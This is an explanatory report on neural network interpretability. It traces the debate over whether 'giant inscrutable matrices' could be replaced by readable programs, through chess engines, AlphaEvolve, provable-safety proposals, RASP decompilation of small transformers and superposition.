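Some people on the forum, including the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, had complained that modern AI consists of "giant inscrutable matrices". Many of them concluded that researchers should build AI from parts that are easier to understand. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied that there is probably no better alternative.

1a3orn's first reason was that general intelligence probably has to be connectionist, meaning that it needs a massive number of simple, uniform, connected units, or a functional equivalent. Animals became more intelligent by evolving more neurons. Humans did so even though large heads make birth dangerous, and flying animals, which can't carry a heavy skull, evolved smaller neurons so that more would fit. AI research followed a similar path. Thousands of specialists spent years writing separate programs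 to classify images, transcribe speech and translate languages, and then simple networks overtook those programs within a few years. 1a3orn did not call this a proof, but asked what doubters would predict instead.

The second reason was that networks are hard to read because of what they learn. A network trained on images needs detectors for lines, curves, eyes and faces. Text covers everything people can discuss, including things that don't exist, so a model that predicts text well has to represent most of the world. 1a3orn therefore expected any learned model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 to be very hard to read at first, whatever components it was built from. The post also lists successes to show that the difficulty can be overcome. For example, researchers had reverse-engineered small networks, found a unit that responded to Catholicism, and edited a language model so that it placed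 the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

The main critic in the comments thought this position was close to self-contradictory. The critic argued from the translation premise that once people know what the units of a curve detector do, they can replace those units with ordinary code without changing the network's behaviour. Doing this for every part would turn the network into "what's basically GOFAI". So anyone who expects interpretability to succeed should accept that such a program exists, and may reasonably wish people had looked for it directly.

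The successes on 1a3orn's list support this claim less than the critic assumed. Only the small reverse-engineered networks had a formula that could run in their place. Knowing that a unit responds to Catholicism doesn't provide the code to replace it. Olah made curve detectors by hand, but they were still units with weights.

Another commenter agreed that easier alternatives probably don't exist, but objected to blaming the subject matter alone for the difficulty of interpreting networks. Networks also store more features than they have units, so the features overlap, which adds to the difficulty.

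### Uniform parts

The critic also rejected the inference from brains, for the reason given in step 5. Transistors are simple, uniform units too, yet they run spreadsheets and chess programs that look nothing like a neural network. Running a neural network on a chip therefore adds a second layer of connected units, which the critic did not think was strictly necessary.

This is a good answer to anyone who infers the form of a brain's software from the brain's parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn had used the VAX in the same way in 1988. But the comparison doesn't show that the software for intelligence can be readable. A chip runs whatever fits in its memory, including a spreadsheet or a table of two billion weights. Its transistors would be the same whether every intelligent program were short or every one were a table of weights.

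Part of the dispute is about what "connectionist" means. The post's definition includes "functional equivalents", so it arguably covers every computer, and one commenter went on to call category theory, a branch of pure mathematics, connectionist. In that broad sense, the claim that intelligence must be connectionist is true, but it rules nothing out, including a program written by hand. The claim conflicts with step 5 only if it means that the system must learn the strengths of its connections. Learning changes the connections in a brain, but a chip's wiring stays the same whatever it runs, and anything its programs learn is stored in memory.

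Brains may also be less uniform than both sides assumed. 1a3orn suggested that cleverer animals have more undifferentiated tissue, such as the cerebral cortex, which can rearrange itself. A commenter who had spent years studying the brain disagreed, saying that a neuron's long-range wiring is mostly settled before birth. If a neuron were the size of a house, with its inputs in San Diego and its output in Manhattan, learning could move either end by a few houses but never move the output to Washington. Someone else replied that an artificial network's wiring doesn't change at all, yet adjusting the strengths of its connections is enough to make it do very different things.

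### What evolution could have built

Evolution works through small changes, and each has to leave an animal that can survive. One commenter compared networks to legs. Wheels use less energy on flat ground, but an animal has to keep its moving parts connected to the rest of its body, so it grows legs. In a related discussion, someone mentioned steel bones, which no series of small and useful changes would produce. Small changes may be unable to produce written programs for the same reason. A random change to a line of code usually breaks the program, while a slight change to the strength of a connection in a network usually has a slight effect.

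We can put this in terms of probability. Let E be the fact that every intelligent animal thinks with neurons. Bayes' rule gives the effect of E on the odds that intelligence requires networks:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E, if intelligence requires networks) / P(E, if it doesn't)

The top probability is 1. If evolution's small steps can lead only to networks, the bottom probability is also close to 1, and the odds hardly change. If evolution had an even chance of finding some other design at least once, the odds double, which is still a modest change.

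1a3orn stressed that intelligence arose separately in very distant species. But mammals, birds and octopuses all inherited neurons from a common ancestor. Although large brains evolved several times, these animals are not independent evidence about whether intelligence evolves with neurons or with something else.

The record of AI is better evidence, because engineers don't have to work in small steps. Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as logical statements. Almost forty years later, Cyc had tens of millions of statements but nothing like the general abilities of GPT-4. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed. A network called AlexNet failed on 15.3%, while the best entry that relied on hand-designed features failed on 26.2%. This record bears mainly on step 4. It shows that people have looked for such programs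 for decades, mostly on much slower computers, without finding them, but it is weaker evidence that no such program exists.

### A network as a decision tree

1a3orn replied to the critic that someone may be able to convert a learned algorithm into another form, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have discovered it in that form, even in the lifetime of the universe. 1a3orn's example was a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, each depending on the earlier results, until it reaches a "leaf" that gives the final result.

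The conversion works for networks whose units follow the ReLU rule, under which a unit outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Çağlar Aytekin described a general version in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). A ReLU network for exclusive or can have one hidden unit with the total x + y and another with the total x + y − 1. The output is the first activation minus twice the second. As a tree, this becomes:

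1. Is x + y greater than 0? If not, the answer is 0.
2. If so, is x + y greater than 1? If not, the answer is x + y.
3. If it is, the answer is (x + y) − 2(x + y − 1), or 2 − x − y.

For a larger network, we first check whether each first-layer unit's total is positive. We then know which units output 0 and which output their total, so the totals in the second layer are weighted sums of the original inputs. We check those next, and continue layer by layer to the output. The tree gives the same answer as the network for every input, including 0.5 and 0.5.

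With n hidden units, the tree can have up to 2ⁿ leaves, though some combinations of answers are impossible. The example has three leaves instead of four because the second unit is never on while the first is off. A single layer of 10 units with two inputs has at most 56 leaves out of a possible 1,024. But the number grows quickly with more inputs or layers.

Matus Telgarsky showed in 2015 how much difference layers make. Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as it reaches 1. Feeding the result into another such pair gives a graph with two peaks, and a third pair gives four. Twenty pairs, or 40 units, produce a zigzag with 1,048,576 straight pieces. Each piece has its own formula, so the tree needs at least that many leaves to translate the network exactly, which is too many for anybody to read. The network can also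 be translated exactly into a one-line program that anybody could read: "repeat 20 times: if x is below 0.5, double it, otherwise replace it with 2 − 2x".

Finding a tree directly from examples is a separate problem. The usual methods pick the question that best separates examples with different answers, then do the same within each group. They fail at the first step on exclusive or, because asking about x or y alone leaves one example with the answer 1 and one with the answer 0 in each group. If x and y are mixed in with 1,000 irrelevant inputs, this step gives no good basis for choosing them.

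A tree also has to learn each leaf from the examples that reach it, while a convolutional network such as InceptionV1 reuses its weights across the image. A tree that splits on pixel values would have to learn the same curve again for each position. This doesn't matter for every task. For example, C4.5 learned trees for splice junctions that did as well as Towell and Shavlik's rules. 1a3orn claimed only that it matters for many substantial tasks.

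The critic replied that an interpretation must recover the network's actual algorithm, not just any equivalent, and that gradient descent writes this algorithm into the weights much as a compiler writes a program into machine code. However, the tree tests one unit at a time, in the order in which the network computes them, so it follows the network's steps quite closely. It is a poor interpretation because of its size. The critic can therefore exclude it only by assuming that the actual algorithm is short, which nobody has shown for most networks.

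### Whether training cost limits design cost

The critic's other reply was that finding the algorithm can't take more computation than the training run did, because gradient descent does find it. The critic added that gradient descent works blindly, so a designer who understood the subject should need fewer steps.

For people who train a network and then translate it, a limit of this kind is the total effort of training and translation. That limit does not apply to the search in step 4, where people have no network to translate.

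Operations alone are the wrong measure, because a person can't direct all of their brain's activity at the search for a program. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train GPT-3. Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10¹⁵ operations per second would probably be enough to match a human brain. At that rate, a brain would perform as many operations as GPT-3's training took in 3 × 10⁸ seconds, or roughly ten years. If the limit applied to human design, one person could have written GPT-3 by hand in a decade, which is plainly wrong.

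Gradient descent also uses information that a programmer lacks, a slope for each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights. A line of code is either there or not, so it has no slope, and a programmer has to reason about a change or try it out. The training text is another obstacle, because a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 1,700 years to read its roughly 300 billion tokens, or pieces of words.

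The claim about understanding is sounder. Suppose the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of 100 inputs. Gradient descent on an ordinary network tends to fail here because the gradient contains almost no information about the subset. Someone who suspects parity can write each example as an equation and usually solve for the subset from slightly more than 100 examples. But designers often have no theory or the wrong one, as happened with the biologists' rules for promoters.

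The critic had conceded that networks do better at "blind development", when people know what a system should do but not how it should work. 1a3orn replied that this exception includes intelligence itself, the ability to enter an unfamiliar domain and adapt. This reply confuses what the designer doesn't know with what the system doesn't know. People wrote gradient descent by hand, and a designer could fully understand a method of learning but still build a system that knows nothing about the domains it will explore.

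### Where the facts would go

An AI may be unreadable even if people write its learning algorithm by hand. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, asked whether the source code of a hand-built AI would contain facts such as "tires are usually black". If it did, the code would be too long and complicated for anyone to follow, since there are many types, some are not black, and muddy ones stop looking black. If it didn't, the code would have to define an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm might be short and clear, but the one that produced GPT-3 was too, and the resulting model was still unreadable.

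Several people replied to Byrnes that there is a middle ground. One hoped for a learning algorithm that stores each concept in a known format and uses it in a known way, so that people could follow the system's reasoning even if it had a billion concepts. Another was willing to leave the system's knowledge of the world unreadable as long as its values were readable. The critic of 2023 had similarly thought that an agent's rules for acting are probably very simple compared with its model of the world.

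These proposals keep part of step 5, since people would write the framework and learning would fill it in. But they drop the claim that people could write the whole program, and it remains open whether filling in the framework requires a neural network.

### Chess engines

A different commenter in the 2023 exchange predicted that a hand-written approach could work, mainly in a world where people had given up on neural networks. Where both approaches exist, the commenter expected networks to succeed first and the hand-written approach to be slower, but not astronomically slower. Since nobody can observe a world where people gave up on networks, the commenter offered chess as evidence.

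A chess engine's search looks ahead through possible moves, and its evaluation scores each position the search reaches. Until 2020 the evaluation in Stockfish, a free engine, was hand-written code that added up terms a chess player would recognise, such as piece value, king safety and pawn structure. The developers adjusted the numbers in this code by having versions of the engine play each other in a huge number of games. With this hand-written evaluation, Stockfish was already far stronger than any human player.

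In September 2020 the developers released Stockfish 12, which also used a type of neural network that Yu Nasu had designed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network had about ten million weights. Each move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine could update the first layer with little computation. The developers reported that the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games against Stockfish 11 as it lost. They kept the old evaluation for some lopsided positions, then removed it from the code in 2023.

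Stockfish partly supports the commenter. People wrote a readable program that played better than they could, so hand-written code can work in a narrow field. The hand-written evaluation also helped train the first networks, which learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching with it. But chess programmers had been refining such evaluations since the 1950s, and a network overtook the best of them within months of being added to Stockfish. More hand-written terms might eventually have closed the gap, but the developers had little reason to try once they had the network.

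Thomas McGrath and colleagues compared human and learned concepts more directly in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022). They used simple probes to predict the terms of Stockfish's old evaluation from the activations of the network in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess by playing against itself. This worked for many of the terms, so a network can learn ideas in training that people had already put into code. It is harder to tell what else such a network has learned, and nobody seems to have rewritten Stockfish's network as a readable evaluation that plays equally well.

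Stockfish's search is still hand-written, so the engine looks like the compromise suggested to Byrnes, in which people can read the framework but mostly can't read the judgements.

### Programs that a network writes

One reader of the 2023 post imagined a version of ChatGPT written entirely in Python. It would have a chess engine, an algebra package, a checker for rhymes and a giant list of facts. If someone changed the entry for penguins from Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in its poems about Canada. The reader accepted that people would take far too long to write all this, but asked whether an algorithm could generate the code.

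Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, does this for much smaller programs. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. Language models propose changes to the code, the system runs and scores each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The finished program runs without the language models.

One result was a rule for Google's data centres, where a scheduler has to decide which machine should take each job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that the job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The rule gives the machine this score, and the scheduler prefers higher scores:

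score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

If a job needs half of both, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it needs 90% of the processing power and 10% of the memory, the score is about −10.1. The second machine would have plenty of memory left but almost no processing power, so the rule avoids it. DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It also said that one reason to prefer this approach to a trained network is that engineers can read, check and debug a formula.

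Any engineer could have typed this formula, but the engineers who wrote the previous rule hadn't. As with the promoter rules, a short program existed, but people found it with the help of a network. AlphaEvolve also doesn't translate the language model that proposes the code. Nobody read the scheduling rule out of the model's weights, and the rule can't do anything else the model does.

The method needs a quick and reliable score, which in this case came from a simulator that replayed past workloads. Some of its other results are less readable. In mathematics, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 used by the standard method from 1969. The code it evolved was a search procedure that used gradient descent, and the answer was a large table of coefficients.

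Chess and scheduling ended up with opposite solutions, probably because a four-term formula captures most of what matters in fitting a job onto a machine, while the value of a chess position depends on a great many small considerations that affect each other. If so, whether a readable program can replace a network depends on the task, and success on one task is weak evidence about intelligence in general.

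### Extracting code that people can verify

In September 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed a research programme that depends on the translation premise. In *Provably Safe Systems*, they argued that people can control powerful AI only if they have mathematical proof that it meets their requirements. Networks are hard to prove things about, so part of the plan is to use them for discovery and something else for the work itself:

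1. Train a network to do a task.
2. Use automated interpretability to extract what it has learned as ordinary code.
3. Have an AI system search for a proof that the code meets a formal specification.
4. Check the proof with a small, trusted program.
5. Run the code in place of the network.

The plan incorporates both 1a3orn's point about discovery, since training comes first, and the critic's point that the network needn't be part of the final system. Its main attraction is that a proof is much easier to check than to find, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it or even the interpretability tools that extracted the code. If the extraction went wrong, the code would fail to meet the specification and no valid proof would exist.

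That protection is only as good as the specification. It is easy to specify that a sorted list must contain the same items as the input, in order. But von Neumann doubted whether people could put a task like recognising a triangle in a sketch into words at all. Andrew Dickson made a related argument in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), that a proof applies to a mathematical model of the world, and nobody has models of people, biology or society accurate enough to rule out the harms that worry Tegmark and Omohundro.

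Code can also be easy to read but hard to prove things about. One short program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds 1, and then repeats. Every starting number that anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have been trying since the 1930s to prove that all of them do. A commenter on Byrnes's post used this example to argue that people who want proofs must restrict how they build a system from the start, since they may be unable to prove anything about code produced another way. Proofs take a lot of work even when the code is written with verification in mind. The operating-system kernel seL4, verified in 2009, has about 8,700 lines of C code, and its proof took about 20 person-years.

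In 2024 Tegmark and Omohundro joined David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Its components are a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. The network doesn't have to be translated into code if the verifier can check each plan or program it produces. Extracting code, as originally proposed, remains an option. Tegmark's group has automated this for small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, but nobody has extracted verified code that could replace a large language model.

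## 2021 to 2026: programs recovered automatically from small transformers

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan needs a tool that turns a trained network into code without a person reading the weights. Tegmark's group built one for recurrent networks, MIPS ("mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis"), which Eric Michaud and colleagues described in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024). MIPS trains a small recurrent network on a task, converts the hidden activations into whole numbers, and searches for a formula that connects them.

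Suppose a network that keeps a running total has an activation of 0.20 when the total is 0, 0.51 when it is 1 and 0.82 when it is 2. The activation rises by 0.31 for each unit of the total, so subtracting 0.20 and dividing by 0.31 recovers the total. The search then finds that each new total is the old total plus the latest input, and MIPS writes this as a line of Python.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that recurrent networks can learn, and it produced correct programs for 32. Asked to write the programs, GPT-4 solved 30 tasks but missed 13 that MIPS solved. GPT-4 had learned from human-written code, which MIPS did not use. This is modest evidence that training can find programs without human code to copy, though people had chosen the tasks and already knew programs for them.

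MIPS relies on a recurrent network's hidden state, which transformers lack, so researchers needed a different kind of program to translate them into.

### RASP

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each position in its input, and every layer adds to these lists, together called the "residual stream". Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to the positions it has access to and brings in a weighted average of the information from them. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

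Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed a programming language around these parts. They called it RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Every value in a RASP program is a sequence with one entry for each position. The language supplies the input itself ("tokens"), the position numbers starting from 0 ("indices") and the length of the input. Programs build new sequences with three kinds of operation:

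- A per-position operation calculates each entry from other entries at the same position. For "hello", 3 × indices gives 0, 3, 6, 9, 12.
- Select compares two sequences and records, for each position, which positions satisfy a condition.
- Aggregate takes the average of a sequence over the positions that select picked out.

A program that reverses a word has two lines:

- flip = select(indices, length − indices − 1, ==)
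- reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

For "pot", the expression "length − indices − 1" gives 2, 1, 0, so position 0 selects position 2, position 1 selects itself, and position 2 selects position 0. Each position selects only one letter, so the average is that letter, and the output is "top". Another short program computes the fraction of letters that are "a". Every position selects all positions, and aggregate averages a sequence that has 1 for each "a" and 0 for every other letter. For "banana", the average is 3/6, or 0.5.

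A select and an aggregate together correspond roughly to an attention head, and a per-position operation to an MLP. A RASP program for a task therefore gives an upper limit on how many heads and layers a transformer needs. But a transformer that has learned the task may do it differently. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav compared the attention in their programs with the attention in trained transformers, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) notes that the similarity varied. For reversing a string, the attention patterns matched only partly.

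### From programs to weights, and back

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts the conditions in RASP's `select` operation into attention weights, and turns per-position functions into lookup tables if they have a limited number of possible inputs. Researchers can use the resulting transformer to check their interpretability tools because they already know its algorithm.

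In 2023 the critic on LessWrong compared gradient descent to a compiler, and Tracr shows where the comparison fails. Tracr gives each variable its own place in the residual stream, so someone who knows the layout can read the program back. Gradient descent has no list of variables to work from, and the network it trains often stores features in overlapping directions and may not contain a short program.

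Early attempts to recover programs from weights avoided this difficulty by working on compiled networks. For example, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated random RASP programs and compiled them with Tracr to get pairs of programs and weights for training a decompiler. This method can produce as many training pairs as the decompiler needs, but all the weights in them come from programs.

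Researchers had some reason to expect short programs in ordinary trained transformers too. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) wrote in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that short RASP programs define functions that transformers can easily represent. They conjectured that if a task has such a program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. The transformer would have learned the program's rule, which applies at any length, rather than memorising patterns that work only on short inputs.

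### An exact translation that nobody could read

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested this conjecture in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* by extracting programs from transformers they trained in the ordinary way. The transformers had the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, but were much smaller, with one to four layers.

This version of RASP is closer to what a transformer does. Select gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no. Aggregate turns the scores into weights with the softmax formula, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Another operation, project, turns a variable into a score for each possible output token.

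The scores come from a table. If a head compares tokens with tokens, the table has a row for each token that might attend and a column for each token it might attend to. Researchers can calculate the table by multiplying the network's embedding matrix, which converts tokens into the residual stream, and the head's query and key matrices. The table's size depends on the number of different tokens, not on how many numbers the network uses for each position.

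Layer normalisation does not fit this scheme. It subtracts the average from the list of numbers at each position and divides by the list's spread before a head or MLP uses the list. The spread depends on everything in the list, so the contributions of the token and its position can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed number can replace the spread without noticeably changing the network's behaviour. They prove that if this substitution is exact, some program in their language gives the same output as the network for every input, and the program's tables and functions can be calculated from the network's weights.

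This is step 2 of the argument again, now for transformers, but the program is enormous. It needs a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. A network with one layer and one head already takes 13 lines:

- four selects, because tokens and positions can each be compared with tokens and positions
- two aggregates, one for tokens and one for positions
- one function for the MLP
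- five projects
- one line that adds up the scores and makes the prediction

With four heads in each layer, and the MLP split into one function per input, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. Select compares variables in pairs, so the number of lines grows about a hundredfold with each layer. The program for a network with one such layer has 56 lines, and the program for a network with four has 16,201,616. By the same formula, a network with GPT-3's 96 layers and 96 heads per layer would need about 10⁴³⁷ lines.

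### Pruning the program

Huang and colleagues shorten the program by removing connections that have little effect on the network's outputs. They give each connection an adjustable gate that, when closed, replaces the information the connection carried with a constant. Gradient descent sets the gates and constants to reduce both the number of connections left and the difference between the pruned network's outputs and the original's. Changing the relative weight of these two goals produces a range of programs, some shorter and some more accurate.

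They never write out all 16 million lines. They first prune connections between whole heads and MLPs, then expand what is left into separate paths and prune those, and finally prune individual selects. They then try to replace each remaining table or function with an entry from a library of simple operations, such as "the token equals the one being looked for" or "the position just before this one".

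They measure success by fidelity, as defined earlier, which they call match accuracy. The program has to choose the same output as the network at every position where the network was trained to give an answer. They count a translation as successful if the program does this on at least 90% of random test inputs, and they keep the shortest program that passes.

### Three lines for the most frequent letter

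In one task, the network reads a string of letters and then a marker that asks for the answer, and it has to name the most frequent letter. The 56-line program and the 16,201,616-line program for this task both shrank to three lines, which amount to:

1. shares = the average of "token" over all positions so far
2. scores = shares, ignoring the markers
3. prediction = softmax(scores)

At each position, "token" is a list with a 1 for the token there and a 0 for all others, so averaging it over the positions gives each token's share of the input. With a marker before and after it, "banana" has eight positions, so the shares are 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n" and 1/8 for "b". The table in line 2 multiplies the shares by 10,000, which gives scores of 3,750, 2,500 and 1,250. The softmax formula then puts almost all the probability on "a".

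This is the 2021 program for computing the share of a's, applied to every letter at once. Huang and colleagues also trained ten one-layer networks that differed only in their random starting weights. After pruning, these networks had seven different circuits, but all ten gave the same program. Méloux and colleagues would have counted the same algorithm in different units as different explanations, but at least in this case, ignoring which units run the algorithm left only one explanation.

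The program is slightly better at the task than the one-layer network it came from. It got nearly every test string right, while the network was wrong on 1.6% of the longest strings. The two agreed on 99% of the test strings. Like the rules Towell and Shavlik extracted in 1993, the program leaves out some of the network's mistakes.

Another recovered program copies a list in which every token is different. Each position first records the token before it. To choose the next token, the program finds the earlier position whose recorded token matches the current one and outputs the token at that position. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the program has just copied 23, it finds the position that recorded 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. Researchers had already proposed this algorithm for the task before a mostly automatic procedure found it in a trained network.

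The length of the recovered program depends on the network as well as the task. The program for strings of brackets nested up to four deep has four lines, but the one for the simpler language of brackets nested up to two deep has nine, because that network gives opening and closing brackets unequal weight and has to correct for this later. Training can also change the algorithm after performance has levelled off. Huang and colleagues decompiled an earlier and a later version of a network that copied lists with repeated tokens. The earlier version matched pairs of tokens with two simple select operations. The later one did about as well but relied on a variable with an entry for every combination of three tokens.

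### Which networks they could translate

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, and 17 formal languages, for which the network had to predict which symbols could come next. For each task, they kept the network that did best on longer inputs, and sometimes others for comparison.

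| Kind of task | Did the best network handle longer inputs? | Tasks | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language | No | 3 | 0 |

One of the failures was parity, which an automaton with only two states can compute. The best transformer got 93.9% of strings right at the lengths it was trained on, but only 63.2% of strings with 101 to 150 tokens, where guessing would get 50%. A task can be hard for a network even if it has a very short program in some language, because the network's operations may suit a different language.

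The researchers conclude that transformers that cope with longer inputs often contain simple programs. They attribute the method's failures to the networks rather than the method, since a network that relies on a patchwork of shortcuts may have no short program to extract. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The recorded failures happen when the researchers replace layer normalisation, so a network might contain a short program that the method cannot extract. They acknowledge this possibility, and the results for bracket languages also suggest it. The method worked for depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not for 3, although the network for depth 3 made no mistakes and nothing about that depth should make a program harder to find.

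The study also examined six networks that were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. Their chaotic behaviour on long inputs might have been the only obstacle to translation, so the program had to match each network only on inputs of up to 50 tokens. The method then worked for three of the six. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still reduced the match to almost nothing. So this kind of translation can fail even when a network is reliable on the inputs it was trained for.

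The link between handling longer inputs and being translatable into a program also doesn't hold for every network. The researchers retrained networks from ten random starting points per task. All ten networks that copied lists with repeated tokens handled longer inputs, but the researchers could translate only seven of them. For a task that interleaves three strings of 0s and 1s, they translated two networks, neither of which handled longer inputs.

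These results support steps 1 to 3 for networks that have learned a rule simple enough to work on inputs of any length. They support step 4 less strongly, because people had chosen tasks with known solutions and had already written down several of the algorithms.

### A transformer built to be translated

In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues restricted a transformer so that gradient descent could only produce networks that convert directly into programs, as *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) explains. Zhang, Bi and colleagues did something similar in *Weights to Code* (2026). They changed the network before training it, which made the program easier to extract.

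Zhang and colleagues' Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate variables, each a single number, and every part of the network adds a new variable instead of changing the old ones. An attention head copies one value from one position, and each small MLP normally reads just two variables. The heads and MLPs can blend several possible sources at first, but training gradually forces them to pick one. The trained network is in effect a diagram of simple operations.

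To extract the code, the researchers check whether each attention head always looks back a fixed distance or picks the largest or smallest recent value. For each MLP, a program searches for a formula that fits its inputs and outputs. The researchers then work backwards from the model's output, substituting formulas for variables until only the model's inputs remain.

In one task, the network has to compute exclusive or for the latest two inputs. If x is the latest input and y the one before, the extracted code is:

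- v = 3.57 × (y − 0.41) × (x − 0.41) − 0.61
- output = −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y

For inputs of 1 and 1, this gives about −0.01, and for 1 and 0 about 1.00. Multiplying out the brackets and rounding gives x + y − 2xy, which exactly equals the exclusive or of x and y when both are 0 or 1. This formula is easy to recognise, but the raw code, though fully explicit, looks almost as arbitrary as a set of weights.

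The extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. These counts overstate how well both methods work, because Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from the MIPS benchmark and left out those whose rules their formula search could not express. But their method also handled five tasks that MIPS cannot process because they involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object.

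They could also influence which algorithm the network learned. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally subtracted one from the other and used the sign of the difference. When they removed the MLPs, it learned to copy the larger number directly. This is useful for someone who wants a program in a particular form, but it also means the program's form partly reflects the designers' choices.

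An ordinary attention head can average a whole string at once, which is the only hard step in the three-line program above. The Discrete Transformer's heads each copy a single value, so it may need more layers as the input gets longer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the network loses some abilities in exchange for readability, and they have tried it only at small scale. The method also can't translate an already trained network. It finds programs by gradient descent, which is relevant to how people might discover them but doesn't show whether an ordinary transformer contains one.

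### Whether the result is a symbolic program

Huang and colleagues work with ordinary transformers, but their programs often keep parts of the original network. Across all their published programs, they replaced 34% of selects, 30% of projects and 19% of MLP functions with simple operations from their library. The rest remain learned tables and functions, though the researchers simplified many of the tables by pushing the entries towards zero and whole numbers.

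A learned table can be readable. One of the formal languages consists of strings of a's, then b's, then c's, d's and e's, with at least one of each. The program for it is a table of which letters can follow each letter. For example, "a" or "b" can follow "a", and "b" or "c" can follow "b". The table's rows and columns have names and its entries have an obvious meaning, so it meets this report's definition of a symbolic program as well as a list of rules would.

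The program for sorting numbers is harder to classify. It has five lines, but one depends on a table with more than 22,000 entries, and another applies an MLP that no library operation could replace. The table has a clear pattern, with the highest scores going to numbers slightly larger than the current one. The MLP seems to pick out the strongest candidate. The library has an operation that does this, but substituting it evidently changed the network's behaviour too much, perhaps because the MLP also detects when no larger number is left and the list should end. The researchers worked out what the MLP does from examples of its inputs and outputs, and their description is readable, but the program still has to run the MLP itself.

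The translation is exact partly because the language allows any table and any function, so each MLP can go into the program whole. This makes the exactness less impressive than it sounds. The theorem clarifies how information moves between positions but does not simplify the calculations inside the MLPs. Description length would be a fairer measure than the number of lines, since a line that contains an MLP is as long as the MLP.

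The numbers can sometimes be removed altogether. Huang and colleagues prove that if a program doesn't use positions, rounds its results and meets a condition on its table entries, it can be rewritten in C-RASP, a language that has only counts and true-or-false statements. Their proof introduces a separate statement for every value that each number in the program could take, so the new program is symbolic but can be much longer than the original.

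The short programs for finding the most frequent letter and for copying are symbolic by any reasonable standard. The sorting program has a readable outline, but part of it is unreadable. It could still help someone predict or change the network, though it doesn't complete the replacement that step 3 requires.

Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone could express a whole language model as a simple RASP program, because its training text covers so much, including grammar and facts about the world. They think a language model may still contain short programs for particular tasks. Researchers have found attention heads in language models, called induction heads, that work like the copying program. They have also begun to write programs that imitate individual heads.

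## 2024 to 2026: how much of a language model has been put into readable form

The transformers that Huang and colleagues turned into short programs had at most four layers, and each had learned a single task. A language model has dozens of layers and learns from text on almost every subject. Its units are also harder to label, because most respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. To write down what such a model computes, researchers first have to find its variables.

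### Three features in two units

The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition. A network represents more features than it has units, so it spreads each feature across several of them. Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative, and needs to record three features. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

- A adds (1, 0) to the activations
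- B adds (−0.5, 0.87)
- C adds (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the products and treats a negative total as 0. If only A is active, the activations are (1, 0) and the totals are 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so the layer correctly detects only A. If A and B are both active, each comes out at 0.5 instead of 1. If all three are active, they cancel out and the layer detects none of them.

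The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together, which is true of most things people write about. But neither unit has a single meaning. Someone who labelled the first unit "A" could not explain why B and C push it below zero. (Smolensky's tensor products ran into similar interference when a third role had to fit into two numbers.)

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to recover the list of features from the activations. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it reads. Given a list of activations x, it calculates a strength for each feature and sets the weak ones to 0. It then rebuilds x by multiplying each remaining feature's direction by its strength and adding the results. Gradient descent adjusts the directions and the other weights to reduce the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version, plus a penalty that grows with the number and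 strength of active features. In the example, "A" and "twice A, plus B, plus C" both rebuild (1, 0) exactly, but the penalty is smaller for the first.

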